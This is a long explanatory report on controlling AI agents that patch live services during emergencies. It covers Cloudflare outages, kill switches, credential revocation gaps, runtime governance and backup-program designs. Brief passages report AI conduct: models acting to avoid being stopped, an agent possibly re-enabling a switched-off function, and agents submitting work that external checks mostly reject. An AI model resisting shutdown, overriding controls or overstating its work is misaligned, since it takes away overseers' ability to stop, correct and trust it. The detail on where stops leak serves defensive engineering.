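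Teams can add checks that would reveal such faults. They can watch for change in either direction, as the Netflix method can do when neither direction is clearly bad, so that a sudden drop in refused payments would set off an alarm. They can send test requests with known answers, including some that the service must refuse, such as a payment from an expired card. They can also compare a sample of new records with an independent source. Engineers need to build these checks before the emergency. A patch that opens an unfamiliar security hole could still pass all of them.

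### When the author of a change also judges it

If the agent that wrote a patch also reads the canary's results and decides whether to continue, it saves time but may repeat the mistake it made in the patch. For example, if it wrote the patch assuming that only names of 5,000 characters crash the payment service, it will probably test a name of that length and never try 4,900. An agent's decision to submit its work is also weak evidence that the work is correct. Jarmak cites a set of 1,750 runs in which one of four models submitted work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

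Lonkar simulated agents that update their own prompts, tools or settings to see what happens when the evaluator is too generous. The same reasoning applies to patches. In each campaign, an agent proposed ten updates, each with an even chance of being good or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, good updates raised the true score by 0.25 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. The rule for accepting an update required strong statistical evidence that it improved the score by at least 0.05.

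When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.10, harmful ones seemed to make no difference, and the rule rejected them all. When it overrated them by 0.25, harmful updates seemed to be improvements of 0.15, and the rule accepted at least one in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful updates by chance, so the rule must have accepted nearly all the harmful updates. Larger samples didn't help, because they only measured the inflated score more precisely.

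Lonkar proposes scoring a separate sample with both the usual evaluator and a trusted reference method, estimating the bias from the difference, and correcting for it. With this correction, the rule accepted no harmful updates. It accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, depending on the bias, when each sample had 5,000 observations, but all of them when each had 20,000.

The correction also fails if the separate sample is unrepresentative. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.05 in that sample but by 0.25 in the real evaluation, and harmful updates got through in all 3,000 campaigns. This could happen if a team measured an agent's bias on routine patches and then relied on the result during an attack.

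The simulations assume that the reference method defines the right answer, that observations are independent, and that each update stays fixed during its evaluation. Lonkar also chose the size of the bias rather than measuring it in a real agent. The results therefore show how badly a biased evaluator can fail, but not how often real ones do.

The remedy may be too slow for many emergencies. By Lonkar's planning figures, recognising an update that beats the threshold by 0.1 takes about 85,000 observations per measure for an agent's first update and 232,000 for its hundredth. The payment canary handles 85,000 requests in 14 minutes, but about 68,000 of the observations also need a reference score. An automatic comparison with bank records might supply those scores quickly enough, but human reviewers could not.

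More AI reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, all three miss the same fault less than 1% of the time. If they all work from the same incomplete description of what the software should do, they may all miss the same 20%. Krentsel and colleagues make this point about agents that have the same requirements and the same assumptions about live conditions. For an emergency patch, a simple numerical limit that the agent cannot edit is probably a better final check than a second agent's opinion.

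### Why configuration often skips the stages

Many companies release software in stages but send configuration everywhere at once. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, worked this way when a configuration file disrupted much of its network on 18 November 2025. A faulty change from an AI agent could have spread by the same route, although no agent wrote this one and it was not an emergency change.

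The file listed the features that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. Cloudflare regenerated it every few minutes and sent it to the whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on the underlying database that morning, which made a query return duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the file from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, the limit for the traffic-handling software. The newer version of that software crashed and returned errors to visitors.

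An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first customer errors. Cloudflare didn't stop the bad files until 14:24, and it took another six minutes to send a good one to the whole network. The last services recovered at 17:06. Diagnosing the problem therefore took far longer than detecting it or acting on the diagnosis.

Engineers were rolling out the database change gradually, which contributed to the delay. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept failing and recovering. This looked like an attack, especially as Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. If Cloudflare had also released the file itself in stages, engineers could have compared servers that had the new file with servers that didn't.

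The older version of the traffic software returned no errors when it failed, but it gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have blocked many real people as well. A canary that measured only errors would have missed this failure.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a safer process that the company already used for software. New versions went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with free accounts, and the release system could revert them automatically. Configuration changes, however, reached 90% of servers within seconds. That speed helps Cloudflare respond to attacks, but the company concluded that it is rarely necessary. By then, another instant configuration change had caused the outage of 5 December.

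In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had completed its reforms. A new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes and releases them in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. If software receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one where possible. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates the free customers' copy first. Releases remain frequent even with staging. One of these services started more than 50 deployments in a week, often with several in progress at once.

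AI reviewers now check all of Cloudflare's code against written engineering rules, and a person must review any code that may break those rules. One rule forbids the coding shortcut behind the November crash. Human experts write the rules, so the AI reviewers apply a standard that the code's author did not set. Cloudflare says the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because the fault crashed servers as soon as they loaded the file.

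A delayed fault is harder to catch, as Cloudflare found on 20 February 2026, while the reforms were still under way. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers had automated the risky manual job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new task should have requested only the blocks awaiting removal, but it left a value blank, so the server returned every block. The task started deleting blocks ten minutes after the release finished at 17:46, so a canary check limited to the release would have missed the fault.

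The task worked through the list gradually, so when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total. Cloudflare has since planned a circuit breaker to stop changes that spread too fast or too broadly. If the task ran at a steady pace, it withdrew about 22 blocks a minute, and a limit of 50 without human approval would have stopped it in less than two and a half minutes, even if nobody had foreseen this bug.

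## How does a kill switch work, and what should it stop?

In February, Cloudflare's engineer could end the damage by stopping one task. Stopping an AI agent during an emergency usually takes more, because the agent may already have deployed software, scheduled jobs and handed work to other systems, all of which can continue without it. So a team needs to know what each switch leaves running.

### Six places to stop

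Suppose an agent has patched the payment service, and the patch charges some customers twice. The agent has also set up an hourly job that retries failed payments and is partway through restarting the 1,000 servers in batches. The team could intervene at six levels.

| What the team switches off | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A function, using a feature flag | The new payment code, once each server reads the new setting | Payments already in progress, the rest of the patch, the agent |
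| The release | The spread of the patch to more servers | The patch on servers that already have it |
| The deployment pipeline | All new releases, including corrections | Everything already deployed, and changes the agent makes by direct command |
| The agent's credentials | New actions, wherever a system checks the credentials | Commands already accepted, the hourly job, credentials the agent passed on |
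| The agent's process | The agent's own planning and local work | Commands on other machines, the hourly job, other agents it started |
| The model service | New decisions by every agent that uses the model | Scripts already started, all deployed code |

A feature flag is the best way to stop the double charges, if someone put the new code behind one before releasing it. tianpan.co's *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* recommends separate flags for each operation and each group of customers, so that a fault in one does not force a team to switch off everything. Halting the release helps only if the patch has not spread far, and freezing the whole pipeline also delays the fix unless engineers can still release one. Cutting off the model service is the least selective option, since it also stops agents that are repairing something else.

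Disabling a function with a feature flag may not be enough while the agent is still working. An agent told to restore payments could mistake the disabled function for the fault and turn it back on. The team should therefore also revoke the agent's credentials, and the agent should never have permission to change the switches that control it.

### What continues after the agent stops

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a stop can look complete when it isn't. An operator cancels an agent's task, revokes its credential and sees that its process has exited. But the agent had already put a message in a queue, and a worker on another machine now picks it up and carries out the instruction.

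Zhu and Wang propose that every system where an action could take effect should refuse further work that depends on the stopped agent's permission. In a small set of simulated runs, a job scheduled before the stop still took effect in all three runs without this barrier and in neither of the two with it. A worker may also serve a second agent whose permission is still valid, so shutting down everything the stopped agent touched would interrupt legitimate work. If an outside system can neither report its pending work nor refuse it, they argue that the operator should record the outcome as unknown, because a period of silence does not prove that the work has stopped.

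The stop buttons in common agent software have similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, using small scripted programs without a language model so that the results depended only on the framework. Five of the frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, the pause held back only that action and the steps that depended on it, while any other action the agent had started in the same step went ahead. For example, an agent might ask for approval to restart a database while issuing refunds. The operator would see a paused agent and could reject the restart, but the refunds would already have gone out.

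Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran alongside an approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did. Cancelling was also unreliable, because in every framework at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation.

These failures may be rare in everyday use. When Khan connected live models to the frameworks, actions got past the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on a more natural set of tasks the models made their changes one at a time. He also built a separate gate that holds every action until it is approved. The gate prevented all the failures he measured and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't stop actions that don't go through it.

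Revoking credentials has its own weak point, which is delivery. In many systems, an agent's commands pass through gateways that keep a local copy of its permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, split the path of a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
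4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent.
6. No further action takes effect during a set period.

They then broke the path between the fourth and fifth stages. Two receivers each served four gateways, and the researchers cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation as normal. Of the 225 commands in the test, 112 went through its gateways, and all 112 still took effect. That share of about half reflects how the researchers divided the commands, not how often revocations fail. The test shows that an operator's screen can display "delivered" while some gateways are still letting every command through. In another test, with an agent that chose its own next steps, the same kind of fault let 145 actions take effect after the revocation, compared with none when every gateway received it. A control screen should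 therefore report an agent as stopped only when every gateway has confirmed the revocation, and preferably after an independent check that nothing is still changing.

Revoking an agent's permissions also has to revoke those of any agents it started. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which cancelling one permission cancels every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. It also notes that when NVIDIA's OpenShell, software that runs agents in isolated environments, restarts an environment, it invalidates the old credentials and issues new ones.

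Some proposals rely on the agent to stop itself. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes a standard notice that a database or server can show to an agent already working on it, telling it to halt. This could be useful for a well-behaved agent from another company, whose process and credentials the server's owner cannot reach. But in tests, models have acted to avoid being stopped, so a kill switch must not rely on the agent's cooperation.

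### Designing the switch

A switch should reach its target by a path that the target cannot break. If a bad patch overloads the database that holds the payment service's feature flags, the service may be unable to read the flag when the team needs it. Cloudflare had a similar problem, because it controls access to its internal systems with its own security products, which a network-wide outage can take down. According to Cloudflare (2026), only a handful of people could use the emergency routes around those products, and the routes gave access to few tools. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

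How fast the switch acts depends on how the new setting reaches the servers. If each server checks for a new setting once a minute, the change takes 30 seconds on average to reach a server and up to a minute to reach the last one. Sending the setting directly to the servers is faster, but a server that misses the message will keep its old setting. A team can do both, so that a server that misses the message gets the new setting at its next check.

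Engineers also have to decide what a server does when it cannot read the switch. Keeping the last known setting is usually sensible, because a brief fault in the flag service then changes nothing. A server that has just restarted may have no last setting, so it needs a default. Neither default is clearly safe for an emergency patch, since "on" may run faulty code and "off" may reopen the security hole. "Off" is the better default for an agent's permission to change live systems.

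The last choice is how to handle requests that would have passed through the disabled part. The system can block them (failing closed) or let them through without that part (failing open). If a team switches off the payment service's fraud check, the service will refuse every payment if it fails closed and accept every payment unchecked if it fails open. Cloudflare now makes this choice separately for each case where no earlier good configuration is available. Its bot detection fails open because the company considers unscored traffic much better than an outage. A filter that holds back a serious attack should perhaps fail closed.

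### Stops short of switching off

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a wider choice than allowing or blocking an action. In this design, one decision-making component knows the agent's plan, its permissions and what it has done so far. It then directs the existing controls on networks, identities, machines and data. Besides simply allowing an action, it can respond in six ways. If an agent wants to restart all 1,000 payment servers at once, the component could:

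- **pause** the agent until another check finishes
- **escalate** the decision to a person or a more senior agent
- **narrow** the agent's permissions, so that it can restart only ten servers
- **modify** the command, so that the servers restart in batches
- **defer** the restart until a condition holds, such as a completed backup, and reconsider if a deadline passes first
- **roll back** to an earlier checkpoint, if the restart has already happened and caused harm

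The component can step in when the agent forms a plan, looks up information, chooses a tool, fills in the details of a command, executes it, receives the result or records what happened. Execution is the last point when blocking alone is enough. After that, the system needs a checkpoint from before the command, and often compensating actions too. Tallam would require explicit permission before irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

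Narrowing is probably the most useful of these responses in an emergency. An agent that may only read logs can continue its diagnosis while people take over the repair, so the team does not lose the agent's work. Pausing is risky because it can leave a repair half finished. If the agent has taken 300 servers out of service to restart them, a pause leaves the payment service without 30% of its capacity until somebody finishes the job. Khan's results also suggest that many teams would have to fix their agent software before a pause would stop everything they expect it to.

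Tallam's design fails closed. If a control needed for an action is unavailable, the action does not go ahead. This is a good default for ordinary work, but an incident-response agent may be needed because the identity system is down, and that same fault would then block the agent from repairing it. A team could approve a few easily reversed repairs in advance and provide a local control for them that works without the central systems.

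The evidence for the design is still limited. Tallam tested the decision-making software, which took a few millionths of a second per decision, but not a complete system with live agents. The claim that six responses cover every need is supported only by argument.

### Permission that expires

A stop signal can get lost, as it did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. One protection is to give agents permission that expires unless a central service, the issuer, renews it. Zhu and Wang trace the idea to leases, which Gray and Cheriton proposed in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across computers.

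Suppose each agent holds a credential that lasts five minutes. To stop one agent immediately, the team sends a revocation to the gateways and tells the issuer to refuse the agent's next renewal. If the gateways never receive the revocation, the agent keeps its access for at most five more minutes, long enough for up to 30 commands at one every ten seconds. If the credential lasted a day, the agent could run more than 8,000.

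The drawback is that agents depend on the issuer. If the issuer fails, no agent can renew its credential, and all 1,000 halt within five minutes, including any that are trying to repair the issuer. Renewing early gives agents some leeway, and the table assumes that each agent renews when half of its credential's life is left.

| Credential lasts | Longest access after a lost stop signal | Issuer failure that halts no agents | Renewals per second for 1,000 agents |
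|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | up to 30 seconds | 33 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | up to 2.5 minutes | 6.7 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | up to 30 minutes | 0.6 |

The best lifetime depends on the permission. A team might let permission to change live systems last five minutes and permission to read logs last an hour. If the issuer failed, repairs would stop quickly but agents could still investigate. A second issuer makes a total failure less likely, but every stop must then reach both issuers. Agents should also wait a random interval before retrying, because 1,000 simultaneous requests could overload an issuer that has just recovered. A similar rush of restarting software prolonged Google Cloud's outage of June 2025.

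The five-minute limit holds only if the stop reaches the issuer and the gateways check the expiry time on every command. It also applies only to new commands. The hourly payment job from the earlier example would keep running if it used the payment service's own credentials, so somebody would still have to find and remove it.

### When a kill switch caused the outage

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began with an urgent protective change, and the company's kill switch triggered the failure. No AI agent was involved.

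The urgent problem was a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a site's servers and had the maximum severity score of 10. At 17:00 GMT on 2 December, before the flaw was publicly announced, Cloudflare (2025) deployed rules across its network to block requests that tried to exploit it. The company had seen no such attempts when it announced the rules the next day.

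Cloudflare's filter inspects each request by holding its contents in memory, up to a limit of 128 kilobytes. Next.js, a widely used framework built on React, accepts requests of up to one megabyte by default, so engineers began raising the limit to match. According to Cloudflare's incident report (2025), they used the company's gradual release system. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing new rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool then, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.

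Cloudflare's engineers made this second change through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds. The test rules ran through a rule with the action "execute", which makes the software evaluate another set of rules. Cloudflare had a kill switch for faulty rules and had used it in several earlier incidents. The engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had applied the switch to an "execute" rule before.

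The switch did skip the rule, but later code tried to read the results that an "execute" rule normally produces and crashed because there were none. The mistake had been in the code for years. Nearly every request returned an error for customers who were on the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and used its standard set of managed rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served. The newer version of the software, written in a language that prevents this type of error, was unaffected.

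The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had taken full effect by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reverted the change at 09:11, and all traffic had recovered by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the incident began. Cloudflare says its engineers identified the problem shortly after the change, but its report does not explain why they did not revert it until 09:11.

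### Fast switches and gradual ones

Cloudflare's kill switch was fast because it skipped the stages that catch bad changes. Releasing a switch gradually would make it safer, but the original harm would continue on each server until the switch reached it.

Suppose a bad patch to the payment service is causing 29,400 extra failures a minute, as in the earlier example. Trying the kill switch on ten servers for one minute leaves the patch running on the other 990, which causes about 29,000 failures. If the team instead used the switch on every server at once, and it broke every request for the 25 minutes they took to reverse it, the service would lose 15 million requests. The trial is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a one in 500 chance that the switch has such a fault and that the trial would reveal it. The chance could easily be higher for a switch that nobody has ever used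 on this type of rule. It may well be lower for one that the team recently tested on the same function, and the team should then use it on every server at once. The team should also skip the trial if the patch is destroying records, because even a minute could do permanent damage.

Testing can therefore resolve much of the conflict before an emergency. A team can test each switch during quiet periods, on each kind of function it is supposed to disable, and roll out each test in stages. If Cloudflare had tested its switch on a single "execute" rule on a few servers, the crash would probably have shown up immediately.

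Teams can reserve the fast path for cases that need it. Cloudflare's test tool was harming nobody, so shutting it down gradually would only have delayed the increase in the memory limit. Cloudflare's Snapstone system can handle this kind of control setting, and the company says that its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases". Safety work needs the same care as other changes. The February 2026 outage began with an automation that Tuber and Trumic describe as part of Cloudflare's safety programme.

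### Commercial kill switches for agents

*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes laws in several countries that provide for halting AI systems, and security companies now sell products that they say can do so. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists products from CrowdStrike, Straiker, JetStream Security, Trust3 AI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold.

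Vendors often make broad claims about their kill switches. In May 2026 ServiceNow said its product could pause, redirect or stop any agent in a company with a single action. In a simulated attack on stage, hidden instructions told an agent to set shipping prices to $1, and one button revoked the agent's permissions and opened an incident report. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the event. Straiker promises in *As AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026) to take any enterprise coding agent offline "in seconds". According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), JetStream says it can stop one agent without disturbing the others, because each has its own access rights, and that operators can reverse the stop.

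CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. An administrator can use it to stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* reports that the launch version stops the agent at a gateway, and that the ability to terminate it on the machine itself will come later. Until then, work that does not pass through the gateway may continue.

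In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga questioned the emphasis on the kill switch. He thinks it is harder to know in time which agent to stop, and to prove afterwards what it did, than to shut it down. In an outage with several agents at work, a team could easily stop the one making the repair.

The companies' announcements rely on demonstrations and executives' statements, and do not report how many actions still take effect after someone presses the kill switch. A buyer can measure this in a test environment by giving an agent a queued command, a scheduled job, a sub-agent and a long-running script, pressing the switch, and counting every change that appears over the next hour.

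## What runs after the generated software is switched off?

After the team switches off the faulty payment patch, something still has to answer the 10,000 requests that arrive each second. Restoring the previous version of the program would reopen the hole that the attackers were using. The team could instead run a different program that does the same job, or offer customers a reduced service until a better patch is ready. Engineers have worked on backup programs since the 1970s, mainly for aircraft, railways and other physical systems. Their designs differ mostly in how they detect that the main program has failed.

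### Recovery blocks

A recovery block runs one program, checks its result, and tries another program if the result fails the check. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, which first appeared in 1975, proposed the idea as a defence against leftover design mistakes in software, rather than just hardware faults. It works as follows:

1. The system records its current state as a checkpoint.
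2. It runs the main program.
3. An acceptance test checks the result.
4. If the result passes, the system uses it and discards the checkpoint.
5. If the result fails, the system restores the checkpoint and runs an alternate program from the same starting point.
6. If every alternate fails too, the block reports an error.

In the payment service, the patched program could calculate a charge, and the test could check that the amount matches the order and that the order has not already been charged. The service should contact the card network only after the charge passes the test, because restoring a checkpoint cannot reverse a payment.

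Suppose the main program gets a share *p* of requests wrong, the test catches a share *q* of the wrong answers, and the alternate gets a share *r* of those wrong as well. The share of requests that still go wrong is

*p × [(1 − q) + q × r]*

With *p* = 2%, *q* = 90% and *r* = 10%, that is 0.38%. If the test catches only half of the wrong answers, the figure rises to 1.1%, and even a perfect alternate would lower it only to 1%. A team with a weak test should therefore improve the test before the alternate. This takes preparation because every service needs its own test, as Avižienis points out.

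Recovery blocks also assume that the program works alone. Suppose the payment service sends the ledger a message about a payment at 10:02, then returns to its 10:00 checkpoint. The ledger now contains a payment that the payment service has no record of, so the ledger has to return to its own checkpoint from 9:55. But the ledger had sent the payment service a message at 9:58, so the payment service has to return to a checkpoint from before 9:58. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, call this the domino effect, and a single error can leave a whole group of programs unable to recover. The 1975 remedy was a "conversation", in which interacting programs record their checkpoints together and none continues until all have passed their tests.

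### Simplex

A car can't return to where it was five seconds ago, so a control system has to act before harm happens. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

The switching rule depends on the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. A monitor hands over control before the system leaves them. Suppose the complex controller drives a car towards a wall, and the simple one can only brake, at a rate *a*. If the car's speed is *v* and the handover takes *τ* seconds, the monitor has to switch when the distance to the wall falls to

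*v² / (2a) + v × τ*

At 20 metres a second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a half-second handover, stopping takes 50 metres. If the handover starts 45 metres from the obstacle, the simple controller can't prevent the crash, even if it works perfectly. The margin has to be larger if the complex controller might accelerate during the handover.

Simplex needs a correct monitor, a correct simple controller and a known set of recoverable states. The complex program must also be unable to use up the memory or processing time the other parts need. If these conditions hold, nobody has to prove that the complex program is correct. For example, a system could run any fast sorting program, then check that the output is in order and contains the original items. If the check failed or the fast program took too long, the system would use a slow but proven program instead. The final list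 would be right even if an AI agent had written the fast program badly. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

Sha thought that a simple, reliable core mattered more than having several different programs. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, notes that dividing a development budget among several versions can make a system more reliable or less so. The reason is that each version gets less work. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own slides, uses an exponential formula for reliability. As an illustration, suppose a program with complexity *C* and development effort *E* completes its mission without failing with probability

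*e^(−C / E)*

With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, a single program succeeds 90.5% of the time. Three versions with a third of the effort each succeed 74.1% of the time, and a majority of them succeeds only 83.3% of the time, even if their failures are independent. With *E* = 100, the majority is more reliable than the single program, at 99.7% compared with 99.0%. AI agents weaken this argument because a third version now takes much less than a third of the budget. The assumption that the versions fail independently is a bigger problem.

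### N-version programming and shared mistakes

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in 1978, several versions of a program receive the same input at the same time, and the system uses the majority answer. This doesn't require a separate acceptance test for each service, but it does require outputs that software can compare, a way to handle cases without a majority, and versions that rarely fail on the same input.

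If two versions each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of requests. If the second version fails in 30% of the cases where the first does, both fail on 0.3%. In the payment service, that means 30 requests a second get no correct answer from either version, instead of one.

Correlated failures also make majority voting less reliable. If three such versions fail independently, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of requests. If each pair fails together on 0.3% of requests, the majority is wrong on between 0.3% and 0.9%, depending on how often all three fail at once. At 0.9%, running three versions is barely better than running one, which fails on about 1%.

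*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

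The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been only about 127, according to the calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from California failed on all the same inputs. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

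About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of the problem rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They concluded that voting might help much less than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless.

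For extremely reliable systems, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 requests, independence predicts a joint failure once in 100 million. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million requests without a joint failure. The payment service handles that many in a little over eight hours, so a large online service could run such a test, although an aircraft maker could not. The service would need an independent source of correct answers, because comparing the two versions would not reveal a mistake they both make.

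### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. It used 23 models in five coding tools, each asked to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million further inputs.

Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the 115 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times and so would often fail alongside others by chance, which makes the ratio look mild next to the students' results. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 shared failures, compared with five expected if failures were independent.

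Changing the language or the tool often did not change which inputs caused failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Most shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

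Ron and colleagues also tested every possible trio of programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed. The method is useful, and they take these results as strong evidence of that, but much of the gain comes from outvoting the one very bad program. Without that program, the single programs would average about 173 failures. The worst trios failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty program, because at least two of their members shared the geometry mistake. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests failed afterwards, so choosing Codex would have worked better than voting.

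Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on 224 programming-contest problems with 12 models. A vote among three programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, and a vote among five raised it to 91%. Three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, but only 27% if all three came from the same model. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference. Even the most reliable pair of models, at 97%, did worse than the better of the two alone, at 98%.

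The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where the proportion of pairs with significant overlap rose from 66% to 72%. Part of this increase may be an artefact, since each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests and overlap is easier to detect with more tests. Still, attacks and outages tend to produce unusual inputs, so a team shouldn't count on versions being more independent in an emergency than in these experiments.

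The evidence is mixed on whether better models will help. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. That study measured how often two models gave the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, and its findings may not carry over to code. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

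An agent might also write several candidate patches and choose one by vote. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) tested ten models and found that consensus often picked a popular wrong answer, which it calls the popularity trap. A method that favoured diversity did better, achieving up to 95% of the best result possible from the available candidates.

A fallback written by the same agent that wrote the emergency patch therefore gives poor protection. One written by a different model would be better, and a much simpler program that has already handled real payments is probably better still.

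### Is there a safe state for an online service?

Many control systems can switch to an action known to be safe when their software's output is in doubt. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose system for controlling the wing slats and flaps had two programs. If their outputs differed by too much for a set time, the system disconnected, and backup procedures let the crew continue and land safely. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

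A payment service has no fallback that is safe for every fault. Refusing every payment protects customers from double charges, but it might leave somebody unable to buy medicine. The team often has to choose a fallback before it knows what the fault is.

Parts of the old designs still work if engineers apply them to single requests rather than the whole service. Two versions could calculate the same charge, and if the results differed, the service could hold that payment for review. Voting suits calculations but not actions, because three versions that each charge the card would charge it three times. A recovery block works for any step that the service can check before the step has an outside effect.

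Simplex is harder to apply to a payment service, because nobody has equations of motion for one. Engineers can instead write down rules that must always hold, such as never charging an order twice, and have a small, separate program enforce them. They also need to work out how long the simple program has to take over. Suppose incoming payments collect in a queue that fills ten minutes after the main program goes down. If the simple program takes three minutes to start, the team has to switch within seven. The simple program must also be able to read whatever data the faulty one has written. The same requirement is a common obstacle to returning to an earlier version.

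### Offering less

If no full replacement is safe, the team can keep part of the service running. The options for the payment service could include the following:

| Reduced service | What customers can still do | What engineers need to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Close one function, such as refunds | Make and view payments | A flag for the function, and other code that works without it |
| Read-only mode | View past payments | A block on all changes, including those from scheduled jobs and agents |
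| Cached answers | See recent prices and exchange rates | Stored copies, with an age limit for each kind of data |
| Manual operation | Make a few urgent payments by phone | Trained staff, records they can reach, and a rule for who comes first |

Closing one function is usually the best choice if the team knows where the fault is. If the team doesn't know, read-only mode protects the records from further corruption while people investigate. But it doesn't stop an attacker from stealing data, because the records can still be read.

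Cached answers become less safe as the underlying data changes. An hour-old exchange rate may cost the company a little money, but an hour-old list of stolen cards would let thieves keep spending. The age limit for cached answers should therefore depend on how much harm an outdated one could do.

Manual operation is slow. If each payment takes a clerk two minutes, 500 clerks can handle 250 a minute, while the service normally receives 600,000 requests. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* gives the example of airport staff who write flight information on whiteboards when the display boards fail. Passengers need this information, but the whiteboards are hard to read and update, and staff make mistakes when copying.

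### The objection to fallbacks that rarely run

The AWS article, which the engineer Jacob Gabrielson wrote for the Amazon Builders' Library, argues that companies should almost never build fallbacks into online services. He had made the case inside Amazon since 2006, in the document *Modes Considered Harmful*, according to *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (A Nickel's Worth, 2019). A fallback may go unused for months or years. By the time it is needed, it may contain undiscovered bugs, and the people who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. It also starts running just when the rest of the system is in trouble.

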